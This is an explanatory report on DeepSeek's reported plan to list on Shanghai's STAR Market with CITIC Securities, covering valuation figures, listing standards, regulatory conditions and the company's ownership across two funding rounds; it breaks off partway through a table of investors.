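# DeepSeek's plan to list on Shanghai's STAR Market with CITIC Securities

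## What was reported in September 2026

On 9 September 2026, Reuters reported that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek had hired the securities firm CITIC Securities to prepare an initial public offering (IPO) on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies. In an IPO, a company sells shares to the public for the first time. Reuters cited two people with knowledge of the matter, who spoke anonymously because the discussions were private. They said DeepSeek wanted to begin the IPO process before the end of 2026. Neither DeepSeek nor CITIC immediately responded to requests for comment. DeepSeek has not published a prospectus, the document that describes a company's business, accounts and risks to potential shareholders.

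Bloomberg had reported on 14 July that DeepSeek was preparing for a possible IPO filing, and a day later Reuters cited five anonymous people on early deliberations about the STAR Market. The September report added the name of a securities firm, CITIC Securities, which suggested that DeepSeek may have moved from deliberating to hiring. The same two people said the timing of an offering, the amount to raise and the target valuation were all undecided. The report did not mention which of the STAR Market's entry routes DeepSeek meant to use.

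### DeepSeek, its founder and CITIC Securities

DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou, in eastern China, and trains large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Its operating company dates from July 2023, according to registration records reproduced in DoNews' *DeepSeek增资至约1992万*. It became famous in early 2025, after its V3 and R1 models appeared to rival leading American systems at a lower cost and shook global technology markets. 腾讯科技's *DeepSeek科创板IPO加速，中信或为辅导机构* put its staff at only about 300 in September, when a single team was advertising 150 vacancies.

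For years DeepSeek turned outside investors away. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, largely funded it through his quantitative hedge fund, High-Flyer, which chooses trades with mathematical models. DeepSeek's first outside fundraising, in June 2026 (the "first round"), brought in about 50 billion yuan, of which Liang personally committed 20 billion. The internet company Tencent put in 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion, Reuters reported. 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, cited an October rich list from the Hurun Research Institute that placed Liang, 41, seventh in China with 280 billion yuan.

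CITIC Securities is a large Chinese brokerage and investment bank with a speciality in companies like DeepSeek. 金融界's *DeepSeek据报筹备科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调* (2026) described CITIC's pipeline of mainland listings in AI chips and robots, alongside Hong Kong listings in self-driving and in AI for machines that act in the physical world.

### What a securities firm is hired to do

A company that wants to list in Shanghai needs a sponsor, a securities firm that investigates the company, vouches for its application and usually sells its shares. Before the company applies, the sponsor prepares it and its managers for listing during a supervised period called tutoring. Reuters' *Chinese AI server leader xFusion hires investment bank* (2026) described tutoring as essentially training executives in the finer details of an IPO. After tutoring, the company can file its application, which the exchange reviews.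 The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), the national regulator, must then register the IPO before the sale can go ahead.

"Engaged" can therefore mean several things, and some Chinese reports gave it a stronger meaning than Reuters had. 鞭牛士's *消息称DeepSeek已聘请中信证券进行上市辅导，冲刺IPO* (2026), published at 14:38 Beijing time the same day, reported that DeepSeek had already hired CITIC as its tutoring institution. Two hours later, 金融界's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调，尚未签订正式的上市辅导协议* (2026) relayed a more cautious account from the newspaper 21st Century Business Herald, whose own anonymous source said CITIC was conducting due diligence and no tutoring agreement had been signed. The people who spoke to 腾讯科技 added that DeepSeek had been in contact with several leading brokerages about tutoring, including CITIC. Together, these accounts suggest that in September CITIC was the likely sponsor and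 had begun due diligence, but had no formal tutoring agreement.

### Where the $74 billion and $75 billion figures come from

According to Reuters, DeepSeek was valued at about 500 billion yuan in a private fundraising then under way, its "second round", and the IPO had no target valuation. Reuters had first reported the 500 billion yuan figure in July. Many accounts of the September report gave the valuation as $74 billion or $75 billion, and some attached it to the IPO. 黄 (2026), in *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱*, for instance, wrote that DeepSeek had chosen CITIC and planned to start the listing process within the year at a corresponding valuation of about 500 billion yuan.

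Reuters's figures of $74 billion in July and $75 billion on 9 September are both conversions of 500 billion yuan. The July rate was 6.7704 yuan to the dollar, which gives $73.85 billion. By September the yuan had risen slightly, to 6.7072, which gives just over $74.5 billion. *DeepSeek IPO looms as it chases a $71bn valuation* (Dina, 2026) used a lower figure in July. That figure matches an earlier Financial Times report of a valuation of at least 480 billion yuan, which converts to $70.9 billion at the July rate.

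The phrase "valued at 500 billion yuan" is also ambiguous, because a fundraising has two valuations. The pre-money valuation is the company's value before new investors put money in, and the post-money valuation is that value plus the new money. Suppose new investors put in 50 billion yuan. If the pre-money valuation is 500 billion, the post-money valuation is 550 billion and they own 50/550 of the company, or about 9.1%. If 500 billion is the post-money valuation, the pre-money valuation is 450 billion and they own 10%.

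Those were the terms under discussion that summer. Deal-makers told the magazine Caijing, according to 金融界, that the plan was to raise 50 billion yuan at a pre-money valuation of about 500 billion yuan. China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $7.4 Billion Funding Round at $74 Billion Valuation* (2026), a digest of reports in the Wall Street Journal and the South China Morning Post, gave the valuation in dollars as $74 billion before the investment and around $81 billion after it. Reuters did not specify whether its valuation was pre-money or post-money, though the other reports suggest it was pre-money.

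The distinction between pre-money and post-money valuations also helps to catch mistakes. 字母榜's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* (2026) suggested in July that a round starting from 480 billion yuan pre-money might end above $100 billion post-money. At the exchange rate then, that would have required nearly 200 billion yuan of new money, but the article gave the size of the raise as 10 billion or several times that. The round still raised $15 billion, nearly double the initial target, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026), and at a valuation above 500 billion yuan.

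### Beginning the process is not completing it

A second error was about timing. Il Sole 24 Ore's *DeepSeek*, a machine translation of an Italian wire story, cited Reuters as reporting that DeepSeek was considering a Shanghai listing "with the aim of completing the process by the end of the year". Reuters had written that the company "aims to begin the IPO process this year", and TechNode kept that wording in its summary.

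Signing a tutoring agreement or filing an application would count as starting the listing process, but the shares would still be months from trading. Fewer than four months of 2026 remained on 9 September, and tutoring alone tends to take longer than that, with the exchange's review still to follow. Yicai's *Chinese AI Chip Firms MetaX, Moore Threads See IPO Plans Move Forward* (2025) reported that the chip designer MetaX began tutoring in November 2024 and had finished by late June 2025.

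Other reports on the timetable fit a listing in 2027. One of the July sources told Reuters of an internal target to complete an IPO filing in 2026, which is probably the basis for 腾讯科技's suggestion that DeepSeek might apply within the year. According to foreign press reports summarised by 字母榜, DeepSeek would finish its financial statements by the end of December, apply in late 2026 or early 2027 and list later in 2027. Fortune (2026) gave the second quarter of 2027 as the earliest date. *DeepSeek's Annualized Revenue Nears $500 Million, Boosting Fundraise and IPO Plans*, by Yang, Liu and Osawa, also described a Shanghai offering in 2027. All of this rests on unnamed people describing intentions, and the July sources warned Reuters that the terms and timetable could change.

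### What the money is for

Reuters gave two purposes for the plan and sourced them differently. The first was to raise money for computing infrastructure and model development, which the September report presented as background without attributing it to a particular source. Training and running large models requires many specialised chips and a lot of data-centre capacity, and DeepSeek had told people after the first round that it planned to double its staff across departments, including those working on data centres.

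The second purpose was to retain staff. A single source, separate from the two who described the CITIC engagement, told Reuters that Liang hoped the proceeds would help DeepSeek offer stronger incentives to key staff and researchers. The company had recently lost some of them to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and to the electronics maker Xiaomi. 鞭牛士 described the incentives as "equity incentives", meaning shares or rights to buy them. That is plausible, since a listing gives employees a market in which to sell shares, but Reuters did not specify the form.

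Neither purpose explains why DeepSeek would want a listing in particular. In May, when the company was negotiating its first round, Reuters' *DeepSeek could be valued at up to $50 billion in first fundraising* (2026) gave nearly the same two reasons, computing and employee benefits, for raising money privately. Private investors were still waiting to invest in September. From this, the commentator 黄 inferred that DeepSeek was not short of money and that an IPO appealed because it would provide a lasting source of capital and a more orderly ownership structure. No one at DeepSeek has confirmed this.

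### How strong the evidence is

Nearly everything reported about the plan itself comes from anonymous sources. Reuters cited such sources in July and September, and 21st Century Business Herald and 腾讯科技 each cited their own on 9 September. In November, National Business Daily reported that an informed person had confirmed the CITIC engagement, according to 郑. The agreement between outlets makes it unlikely that the plan was invented. But it is weaker support than the number of articles would suggest, because an outsider cannot tell how many separate people the articles rely on, and much of the remaining coverage only repeats Reuters.

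Anonymous sources can also be right about an event but wrong about its numbers. On 15 July two people told Reuters that the first round had valued DeepSeek at about 450 billion yuan post-money. The next day Anhui Korrun, a listed luggage maker, disclosed that a fund it had invested in had paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect stake of 0.8265%. Reuters calculated that this price implied a valuation of 350.88 billion yuan, roughly 100 billion less than its sources had said the day before. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) used the same disclosure to give a figure of more than 350 billion. DeepSeek is a private company with no routine duty to disclose anything, but Korrun has legal duties to its shareholders when it publishes such a statement.

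Company registration records are firmer evidence than press reports, but they mainly show who owns what. In November the national company register showed a new DeepSeek shareholder, a partnership called Hangzhou Chengyan, through which 31 investors had joined the second funding round. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) cites register entries showing that an investment arm of CITIC Securities holds 7.6522% of the partnership. The partnership holds 17.265% of DeepSeek, so CITIC's indirect stake is about 1.3%. These records document CITIC's investment in DeepSeek, but the register has no entry for a listing sponsor.

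The register also does not show what investors paid. The partnership's registered contributions total about 3.44 billion yuan, while press reports put the round at 105.5 billion yuan. 刘 (2026) noted in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* that DeepSeek had not responded on the amount.

Official rules are the most reliable documents available, but they are also the least specific to DeepSeek. On 17 June 2026 the Shanghai exchange published its Guideline No. 10, which sets out how developers of large AI models can use the STAR Market's fifth listing standard. That standard requires a minimum expected market value and technical achievement, but no profit. 字母榜 called the conditions tailor-made for DeepSeek. A loss-making model developer can apply under these rules, but they don't indicate whether DeepSeek will.

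A tutoring filing would settle the matter, and such filings become public quickly. When the server maker xFusion signed a tutoring agreement with CITIC on 31 December 2025, the filing was on the CSRC's website by 7 January. China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026) reported that the regulator disclosed the tutoring agreement of MiniMax, another Chinese model developer, the day after it was signed. No equivalent for DeepSeek had come to light by late November, when 刘 was still describing the CITIC engagement as market talk. IT之家's *DeepSeek关联公司新增增值电信业务* (2026) reported that a change to the register on 24 November added telecommunications services to the operating company's business. The company's name still ended in the characters for "limited company", which suggests it had not yet converted into a joint-stock company, as a Chinese firm must before it can offer shares to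 the public.

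## Choosing the exchange and meeting its entry test

DeepSeek's choice of exchange determines which entry rules it must meet, who can buy its shares and which governments can delay the sale. Reports since July 2026 have described a mainland listing, and those that name an exchange name the STAR Market. Among DeepSeek's closest Chinese rivals, Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, was considering a Hong Kong IPO in early 2027, according to Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* (2026).

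### Hong Kong

DeepSeek could probably meet Hong Kong's entry rules. The main board has three alternative financial tests, which PwC's *上市要求摘要* (2025) summarises. One requires a market value of HK$4 billion at listing and revenue of HK$500 million (about $64 million) in the latest audited year, but no profit. Yang, Liu and Osawa put DeepSeek's annualised revenue at nearly $500 million, though DeepSeek has published no audited accounts. Applicants normally need a trading record of three financial years, but the exchange can waive that for a company using this test if its directors and managers have at least three years' experience in the business and its management has not changed in the latest audited year. Some specialist technology companies can list with no revenue under a separate chapter of the rules.

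Hong Kong's main attraction is its international investor base. Companies already listed there can also raise more money quickly. On 9 July 2026, the day after a six-month lock-up on its original shareholders ended, Z.ai announced a sale of up to 19.78 million new shares at HK$1,588 each, 13% below the previous close. 字母榜 reported that Z.ai had the full HK$31.4 billion by 13 July, in exchange for only 4.25% of the enlarged company. A company listed on the mainland usually needs exchange review and registration for a follow-on sale. This may become easier, because the reforms the CSRC announced in June include faster introduction of shelf offerings, which let a company register once and sell shares in instalments (昝, 2026, *深化资本市场改革 以制度包容赋能新质生产力发展*).

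The difficulty with Hong Kong is political. Chinese regulators treat a listing there as an overseas listing, so a mainland company needs the CSRC's approval first. Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush*, thought this might be "dicey" for companies working in strategic technologies. Z.ai and MiniMax were both approved, but a Hong Kong plan would still give Beijing an extra decision to make about DeepSeek.

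### Shanghai

A STAR listing would give DeepSeek access to mainland institutions and the mainland's many individual investors. Individuals need at least 500,000 yuan in their accounts and two years of trading experience to trade on the board. If DeepSeek were still making losses, its shares would go into the growth tier, which the exchange created in 2025 for unprofitable companies. At the same time, the exchange amended its rules on risk disclosure statements and the special marking of shares (Shanghai Stock Exchange, 2025).

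Foreign investors have less access to the STAR Market than to Hong Kong's exchange. They can buy some mainland shares through Stock Connect, which links the Hong Kong exchange with those in Shanghai and Shenzhen. The three exchanges agreed in July 2019 to include STAR companies that are also listed in Hong Kong, according to a chronology by the Shanghai Stock Exchange. But Stock Connect covers only shares that are already listed, so investors cannot use it to subscribe to an IPO. Foreign investors would therefore contribute little to the money DeepSeek raised in its IPO, except for institutions that hold a separate licence to invest in mainland securities.

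The mainland market is large enough for an IPO of several billion dollars. Gordon reported that CXMT, a memory chip maker, raised $8 billion in a STAR offering in July 2026. DeepSeek has already invested in STAR offerings. 金融界's *新股消息* (2026) reported that funds belonging to DeepSeek had bought about 175 million yuan of shares in CXMT's offering and 141 million yuan in the robot maker Unitree's.

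Neither Shanghai nor Hong Kong is obviously faster, based on the published timetables. In July, Moonshot was reported to be preparing to list in Hong Kong within six months, and by October the reported date was early 2027. That is close to DeepSeek's earliest reported date in Shanghai, the second quarter of 2027.

A company can also list in one market and then the other. MiniMax began preparing for a mainland listing within months of its Hong Kong debut. Luxshare, an Apple supplier already listed on the mainland, raised $3.1 billion in a Hong Kong listing in July. DeepSeek could list in Shanghai first and seek foreign shareholders in Hong Kong later, though no source reports that it plans to.

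### The United States and its investment limits

American exchanges give companies access to the most capital and have long admitted large loss-making companies. SpaceX alone raised $85.7 billion there in 2026. Accounts of DeepSeek's plans do not mention an American listing, and there are good reasons to avoid one. DeepSeek would need the CSRC's clearance, as it would for Hong Kong. It would also come under a 2020 US law that requires regulators to ban trading in a foreign company's shares if American inspectors cannot examine its auditor for two years in a row.

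US investment limits are a separate matter from US listing rules, because they apply to American investors wherever the shares are. Under Treasury rules that took effect in January 2025, Americans must notify the government of certain investments in Chinese developers whose models took more than 10²³ computing operations to train. Above 10²⁵ operations, the rules prohibit the investment. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gives 37 billion active parameters (the adjustable numbers the model uses for each piece of text) and 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, of training data. The usual estimate is six operations per parameter per token:

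6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

V3 therefore fell between the two thresholds, and a successor needing three times as much computing would have been roughly at the upper one.

The rules exempted publicly traded securities on any country's exchange. They therefore hindered Americans from joining DeepSeek's private fundraising much more than from buying its shares once they trade, and they give DeepSeek little reason to prefer either Shanghai or Hong Kong. The Treasury also keeps a list of Chinese companies with alleged military or surveillance links, whose traded shares Americans may not buy. If it added DeepSeek, American demand would disappear on both exchanges, but the loss would matter more in Hong Kong because its market is more international.

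On 8 September 2026, the day before Reuters reported that DeepSeek had hired CITIC, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese AI companies, including Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict using it to build competing models.

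In talks in July, before the September accusation, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in November. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The accusation would be most awkward in an American listing, because DeepSeek would have to describe it in a prospectus that investors could sue over. It has not obviously ruled out a Hong Kong listing, since Euronews reported four weeks after the accusation that Moonshot planned to list there.

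### Who says why DeepSeek prefers Shanghai

DeepSeek has not said publicly why it chose Shanghai. According to anonymous sources, the company and its founder want to pay for computing and keep researchers. Those are reasons to raise money or to have traded shares, and a Hong Kong listing would serve both. *DeepSeek eyes US$70 billion valuation and Shanghai IPO* (Li, 2026) reports that surging computing costs had forced the company to reconsider its resistance to outside capital, but a Hong Kong listing would also raise that capital.

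The explanations that distinguish between exchanges come from journalists and commentators. Gordon saw a pattern in which "national champions" list on the mainland, at least at first. He used the term for companies that dominate their category or work to replace foreign technology restricted by US export controls, such as CXMT and the chip designer Moore Threads. China's large internet companies still tend to choose Hong Kong. DeepSeek fits the first group fairly well, particularly because a state fund for the AI industry invested directly in its first funding round.

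Industrial policy favours a mainland listing. On 17 June 2026 the CSRC's chairman, Wu Qing, announced that the fifth listing standard would extend to AI, as part of a programme that Global Times' *China's semiconductor companies speed up IPOs in 2026* (2026) linked to technological self-reliance. Li Qiusuo, a strategist at the investment bank CICC, told 昝 that China was among the world leaders in AI but had relatively few listed AI companies. These points explain why the authorities would welcome DeepSeek, but they are weaker evidence of what DeepSeek itself wants.

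Timing may account for some of the difference between DeepSeek and its rivals. Z.ai and MiniMax listed five months before the Shanghai exchange published Guideline No. 10, so they could not have relied on it. DeepSeek's plans became public in July 2026, a month after publication. Moonshot is the exception, since it was still aiming for Hong Kong in October even though the new route was open.

### The five listing standards

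A company applying to the STAR Market must meet one of five ordinary listing standards, summarised in the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Offering Requirements*. Each combines a minimum expected market value with a different test of the business. Expected market value is the offer price multiplied by the total number of shares after the offering.

| Standard | Minimum expected market value | Other tests | DeepSeek's position |
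|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 billion yuan | Profit in each of the last two years, totalling at least 50 million yuan; or a profit in the last year and revenue of at least 100 million | Unknown without accounts |
| Second | 1.5 billion yuan | Revenue of at least 200 million yuan in the last year; research spending of at least 15% of revenue over three years | Likely, if reported revenue is roughly right |
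| Third | 2 billion yuan | Revenue of at least 300 million yuan in the last year; operating cash flow of at least 100 million over three years | Unknown without accounts |
| Fourth | 3 billion yuan | Revenue of at least 300 million yuan in the last year | Likely, if reported revenue is roughly right |
| Fifth | 4 billion yuan | No profit or revenue test; official approvals, a large market, initial results and clear technical advantages | Plausible, under Guideline No. 10 |

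DeepSeek would easily pass the market value test. The fifth standard requires an expected market value of at least 4 billion yuan, which Shen's *Shanghai charts IPO path for cash-hungry AI labs racing against US* gives as $591 million. DeepSeek's second round reportedly started from a pre-money valuation of 500 billion yuan, 125 times the minimum. Even the 351 billion yuan implied by Anhui Korrun's disclosure about the first round is nearly 88 times the minimum. If DeepSeek gave some shares more votes than others, it would need an expected market value of 10 billion yuan, or 5 billion yuan with revenue of 500 million yuan. Its valuation would easily exceed either market value requirement.

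The revenue-based standards may suit DeepSeek just as well as the fifth standard, which most commentary has assumed it will use. Annualised revenue of $500 million is about 3.35 billion yuan, and at that rate DeepSeek would pass the fourth standard's annual threshold of 300 million yuan in five weeks. Annualised revenue extrapolates from a recent short period, so actual revenue for 2026 could be much lower, but it would have to be less than a tenth of 3.35 billion to fail. The year used for the test also matters, because an application filed before the end of 2026 would probably rely on 2025 revenue, while one filed after the 2026 audit could use the later and presumably larger figure.

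Loss-making companies often enter the STAR Market without using the fifth standard. China Securities Journal (2026) reports that by 21 July 2026 the board had 611 companies and had admitted 63 that were not yet profitable and 24 under the fifth standard, so at least 39 of the unprofitable companies used another route.

For years, the fifth standard's most specific condition applied to drug developers, which need at least one core product approved for phase II clinical trials. About 20 companies had used the standard by June 2025, but none had for nearly two years, according to Yicai Global's *Shanghai's Star Market to Launch 'Growth Tier' to Back Tech Startups* (2025). That month the CSRC reopened the route and extended it in principle to AI, commercial spaceflight and the low-altitude economy, which covers drones and similar aircraft. The exchange defined how the standard applies to model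 developers a year later.

Whichever standard it chooses, DeepSeek must also fit the board's technological purpose. AI is on the list of eligible fields in the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *上海证券交易所科创板企业发行上市申报及推荐暂行规定* (2024). The regulator also uses four numerical indicators, set out in a draft revision, the CSRC's *关于修改《科创属性评价指引（试行）》的决定（征求意见稿）* (2024):

- research spending of at least 5% of revenue over three years, or 80 million yuan in total;
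- research staff making up at least 10% of employees;
- at least seven invention patents used in the main business;
- annual revenue growth of 25% over three years, or revenue of 300 million yuan in the last year.

Applicants under the fifth standard are exempt from the revenue indicator. Software companies are exempt from the patent indicator but must spend at least 10% of revenue on research. DeepSeek, a laboratory of about 300 people that trains its own models, should have no trouble meeting the research spending and staffing indicators. Its patent count would matter only if the exchange did not classify it as a software company.

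### What Guideline No. 10 requires

If DeepSeek uses the fifth standard, it must meet the conditions in the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *上海证券交易所发行上市审核规则适用指引第10号*, which took effect on publication. The guideline's fifteen articles set almost no numerical thresholds. The applicant has to argue that it meets each condition, its sponsor has to check the argument, and the exchange decides whether it is convincing. The guideline's stated purpose is to support good model developers that have "not yet" reached a certain scale of revenue. DeepSeek would fit that purpose poorly if it earns billions of yuan a year, but no article excludes a company for earning too much.

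**Core business.** The main business must be independent research and development of large AI models, model services or model applications, in a field that national policy encourages. DeepSeek trains its own models and sells access to them, so it fits this description. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's English announcement, *SSE Issues Review Guidelines on the Application of the Fifth Set* (2026), confirms that both general-purpose and industry-specific models qualify. The distillation accusation could lead reviewers to ask how independent DeepSeek's research has been, but a company can use another model's outputs at one stage of training and still develop its own model.

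The developer must either have made breakthroughs in key technologies, with clear technical advantages and major research results, or be leading a national AI project. Either is enough, so DeepSeek does not need a state assignment, and having a state fund as a shareholder would not count as one. V3 and R1 are the obvious evidence of a breakthrough.

**Benchmark rankings.** To show its technical lead, the developer must discuss its models' scale, capability, robustness and safety, its progress in areas such as agents, and its rankings over the last year in leading Chinese and foreign evaluations. The guideline lists rankings among several kinds of evidence and sets no minimum position, although 字母榜 described a ranking as a requirement. The one-year limit is more of a constraint, because V3 and R1 are too old for their rankings to count in an application in late 2026 or 2027. DeepSeek would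 have to rely on newer models, and Moonshot's K3 had already topped several benchmarks by July.

When a company applies, it must have launched at least one model product that has achieved "large-scale application", with no serious technical setback since. The exchange regards this as evidence that the business model works. DeepSeek's public chatbot and paid developer service are clearly past the launch stage.

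**Usage disclosures.** The developer must support its claim of large-scale use with figures such as users or deployed devices at the end of the reporting period, recent volumes of model calls, download rankings on major AI community sites and examples of use in real businesses. The guideline sets no minimum for any of these. DeepSeek has occasionally published such figures. In March 2025, it reported that its systems had processed 608 billion input tokens in 24 hours. An application would need current figures verified by the sponsor, which are not public. DeepSeek publishes its model weights for anyone to download, which should help with download rankings. Much of the models' use therefore happens on other companies' computers, where DeepSeek cannot count or charge for it.

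**Official approvals.** A developer must complete the assessments, filings and approvals required by Chinese law before offering a model to the public or commercialising it. China has had specific rules for public generative AI services since August 2023. The sponsor would have to confirm the paperwork for each DeepSeek product. This is routine, but missing paperwork can delay an application.

**Industry position and investors.** The company must rank near the top of its industry and be well recognized by others in the market. In the *《上海证券交易所发行上市审核规则适用指引第10号》起草说明*, a drafting note published with the guideline, the Shanghai Stock Exchange added that it would treat investment from experienced professional institutions as an important factor. Under the guideline itself, the company only has to disclose whether it has such investors. Until June 2026, DeepSeek would have had none to disclose.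 Its first round brought in Tencent, CATL and the venture capital firm IDG Capital, among others, and 金融界 listed the private equity firms Boyu Capital and CPE among the new investors in the second. 字母榜 suspected that the second round was partly meant to bring in more state funds before a listing. The two rounds strengthen DeepSeek's position on this condition.

**Market and commercial plan.** The developer needs a clear target market with room to grow and definite plans to commercialise its models. It fails this condition if its commercial prospects are poor enough to threaten its ability to stay in business. DeepSeek may need to draft this part of its application the most carefully. In July, 字母榜 relayed foreign press reports that DeepSeek's managers had told potential investors the company would keep concentrating on frontier research, not short-term commercial projects. Private investors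 accepted that, but a prospectus would have to present a plan for earning money. Growing revenue would make such a plan easier to believe, and the condition does not require DeepSeek to forecast when it will become profitable.

The business must comply with rules on national security, data, privacy, intellectual property, online content and fair competition, and any overseas business must meet Chinese rules on technology exports and cross-border data. The distillation accusation is most relevant to these requirements. An accusation by foreign agencies is not a finding under Chinese law, and Chinese officials have defended the technique. But the sponsor must give an explicit opinion on compliance, so CITIC could not ignore the accusation if it took the role.

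DeepSeek therefore appears to meet the conditions on its business and investors, and probably those on technology and use, though confirming this would require figures it has not published. Peng Zhaohui of Ping An Securities told 昝 that the reform was meant for unprofitable companies with high technical barriers and a clear path to industrial use. DeepSeek's technical record fits that description better than its path to industrial use does.

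### Three years of operation

Whichever listing standard it uses, an issuer must also meet the general conditions in the CSRC's *首次公开发行股票注册管理办法* (2023), the national measures for registering an IPO. It must be a joint-stock company that has operated continuously for at least three years. DeepSeek's operating company was founded as a limited company on 17 July 2023 and had apparently not converted into a joint-stock company by late November 2026.

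Under the measures, the three years run from the founding of the limited company if it converts by exchanging its net assets for shares at their original book value. DeepSeek's three years would then have ended on 17 July 2026, less than two months before Reuters reported the hiring of CITIC. If DeepSeek revalued its assets for the conversion, the count would restart. Converting that way in January 2027 would put off an application until January 2030, so DeepSeek has a strong reason to use book value.

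The exchange's English *Offering Requirements* page is misleading on this point. It says the period runs from the establishment of the joint-stock company, even for a conversion at book value, which would make the exception pointless. Under the CSRC's Chinese text, which is the actual rule, the record starts with the incorporation of the limited company. A bilingual guide by Deloitte (2021) gives the same starting point.

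A related requirement may affect the timetable more. Auditors must have given an unqualified opinion on the issuer's accounts for the last three years. DeepSeek existed for less than half of 2023, so its first three complete calendar years are 2024, 2025 and 2026. An application in early 2027 could include all three, once the auditors had finished the 2026 accounts. An application before the end of 2026 would have to include the partial year of 2023. Early 2027 therefore looks more convenient than late 2026, the other reported filing date.

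The measures also require that, for two years before a STAR listing, an issuer has had the same controlling person and no major adverse change in its main business, directors or senior managers. Its core technical staff must also be stable. Liang's control has not been in doubt, but reviewers could ask whether DeepSeek's recent loss of researchers to rivals amounts to a major adverse change. That would depend on how senior the researchers were and whom DeepSeek names as its core technical staff.

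Finally, an issuer must have no major ownership dispute over its core technology and no litigation that seriously threatens its business. A lawsuit by an American developer over distillation would therefore endanger the application more than the agencies' accusation has so far.

DeepSeek has to identify the listing standard it is using in its prospectus, which will probably be the first conclusive public evidence of its route. The exchange publishes the prospectus once it accepts an application. Before then, the company register should show DeepSeek's conversion to a joint-stock company.

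## Turning a privately funded lab into a company that can be listed

The listing rules are written for a company with identifiable owners, audited accounts and a working board. DeepSeek had no outside shareholders until June 2026 and no finance chief until that September. Much of its preparation will not be public until it publishes a prospectus, but company records and another firm's filing already show fairly precisely who owns and controls DeepSeek.

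### Ownership before 2026

High-Flyer funded DeepSeek until early 2026, according to the Reuters report *China's DeepSeek hires dealmaker as CFO ahead of possible IPO* (AsiaOne, 2026), but did not own it directly. A chart in 智研咨询's *Deepseek技术全景解析* (2025) shows that in early 2025 Ningbo Cheng'en, a partnership that Liang controls, owned 99% of DeepSeek and Liang personally owned 1%. DeepSeek was a sister company of the hedge fund, so it has no parent company to separate from before listing. The ownership records do not show how High-Flyer provided this funding, which could have been through loans, capital or free use of computers.

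Liang had refused outside money because he thought investors would interfere with strategy and push DeepSeek towards quick commercialisation and a listing, according to 投资界's *就等梁文锋敲钟了* (2026). 刘 recalled him saying he was in no hurry to list and that listing was not the aim. 投资界 saw the 2026 fundraising more as a response to rising costs and competition for researchers than as a change of principle.

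### The first round

Word of DeepSeek's first outside fundraising spread in April 2026. On 17 June, Li (2026) reported in *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* that the round had closed. The contributions listed by 金融界 total 50.98 billion yuan, almost two-fifths of it from Liang. Demand was high enough for DeepSeek to dictate the terms. One investment firm told 投资界 that it heard a 2 billion yuan allocation was available and had a day to prove it had the money, but it did not manage to take part.

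Most of the outside investors put their money into Hangzhou Chengli, a limited partnership that holds a stake in DeepSeek. In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business while limited partners supply money and share the returns. Chinese law lets limited partners inspect the accounts but not conduct the partnership's affairs. Chengli's general partner is Hangzhou Chengce, a company in which Liang owns 99%. Liang's company therefore votes the DeepSeek shares that Tencent and the other investors in Chengli paid for.

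In exchange, these investors got preferential access to financial information and priority in investing in later rounds, 金融界 reported. They also accepted a five-year lock-up, during which they may not sell.

The exception was the National AI Industry Investment Fund, a state fund, which put about 980 million yuan directly into DeepSeek. A filing by the robot maker Unitree supports this account. When Unitree sold shares to DeepSeek in August, its advisers had to establish who controlled the buyer. DeepSeek stated that Liang held 31.0078% directly and controlled another 68.7129% through Ningbo Cheng'en and Hangzhou Chengli, for a total of 99.7207%. The state fund's stake accounts for the remaining 0.2793%, which is what 980 million yuan buys at the valuation of 350.88 billion yuan implied by Anhui Korrun's disclosure.

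### The second round

DeepSeek began raising money again in mid-July and increased its initial target twice. Caijing's sources expected investors to sign in late August, but the Wall Street Journal did not report the round complete until 22 October, according to TechNode. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* then gave details of the investors, and the company register recorded the change on 17 November. The round reportedly raised 105.5 billion yuan, the largest venture financing ever by a Chinese AI firm, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026).

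The register gives each investor's share of the new partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, so the unpublished payments can be estimated from Tencent's. Press reports put Tencent's contribution at 10 billion yuan for a 9.5653% share, which would make the total about 104.5 billion. Applying the other shares to that total produces round numbers, such as 8.0 billion yuan for China Mobile, which suggests that the method works. It also gives 7.5 billion for the investment firm Monolith, the same sum that STAR Market Daily's *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (2026) reported separately.

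| Investor | First round (billion yuan, reported) | Second round (billion yuan, estimated from register) |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 | None reported |
| Tencent | 10 | 10 |
| CATL and related funds | 5 | 10 |
| Monolith | 3 | 7.5 |
| IDG Capital | 3 | 3.5 |
| NetEase | 3 | 2.5 |
| JD.com | 3 | Not on the register's list |
| Loyal Valley Capital | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Shixiang | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| National AI fund | 0.98 | Possibly 0.98 (see below) |
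| China Mobile | – | 8 |
| CITIC Securities | – | 8 |
| Fund linked to China Life | – | 5 |
| 19 other entities | – | 43 |

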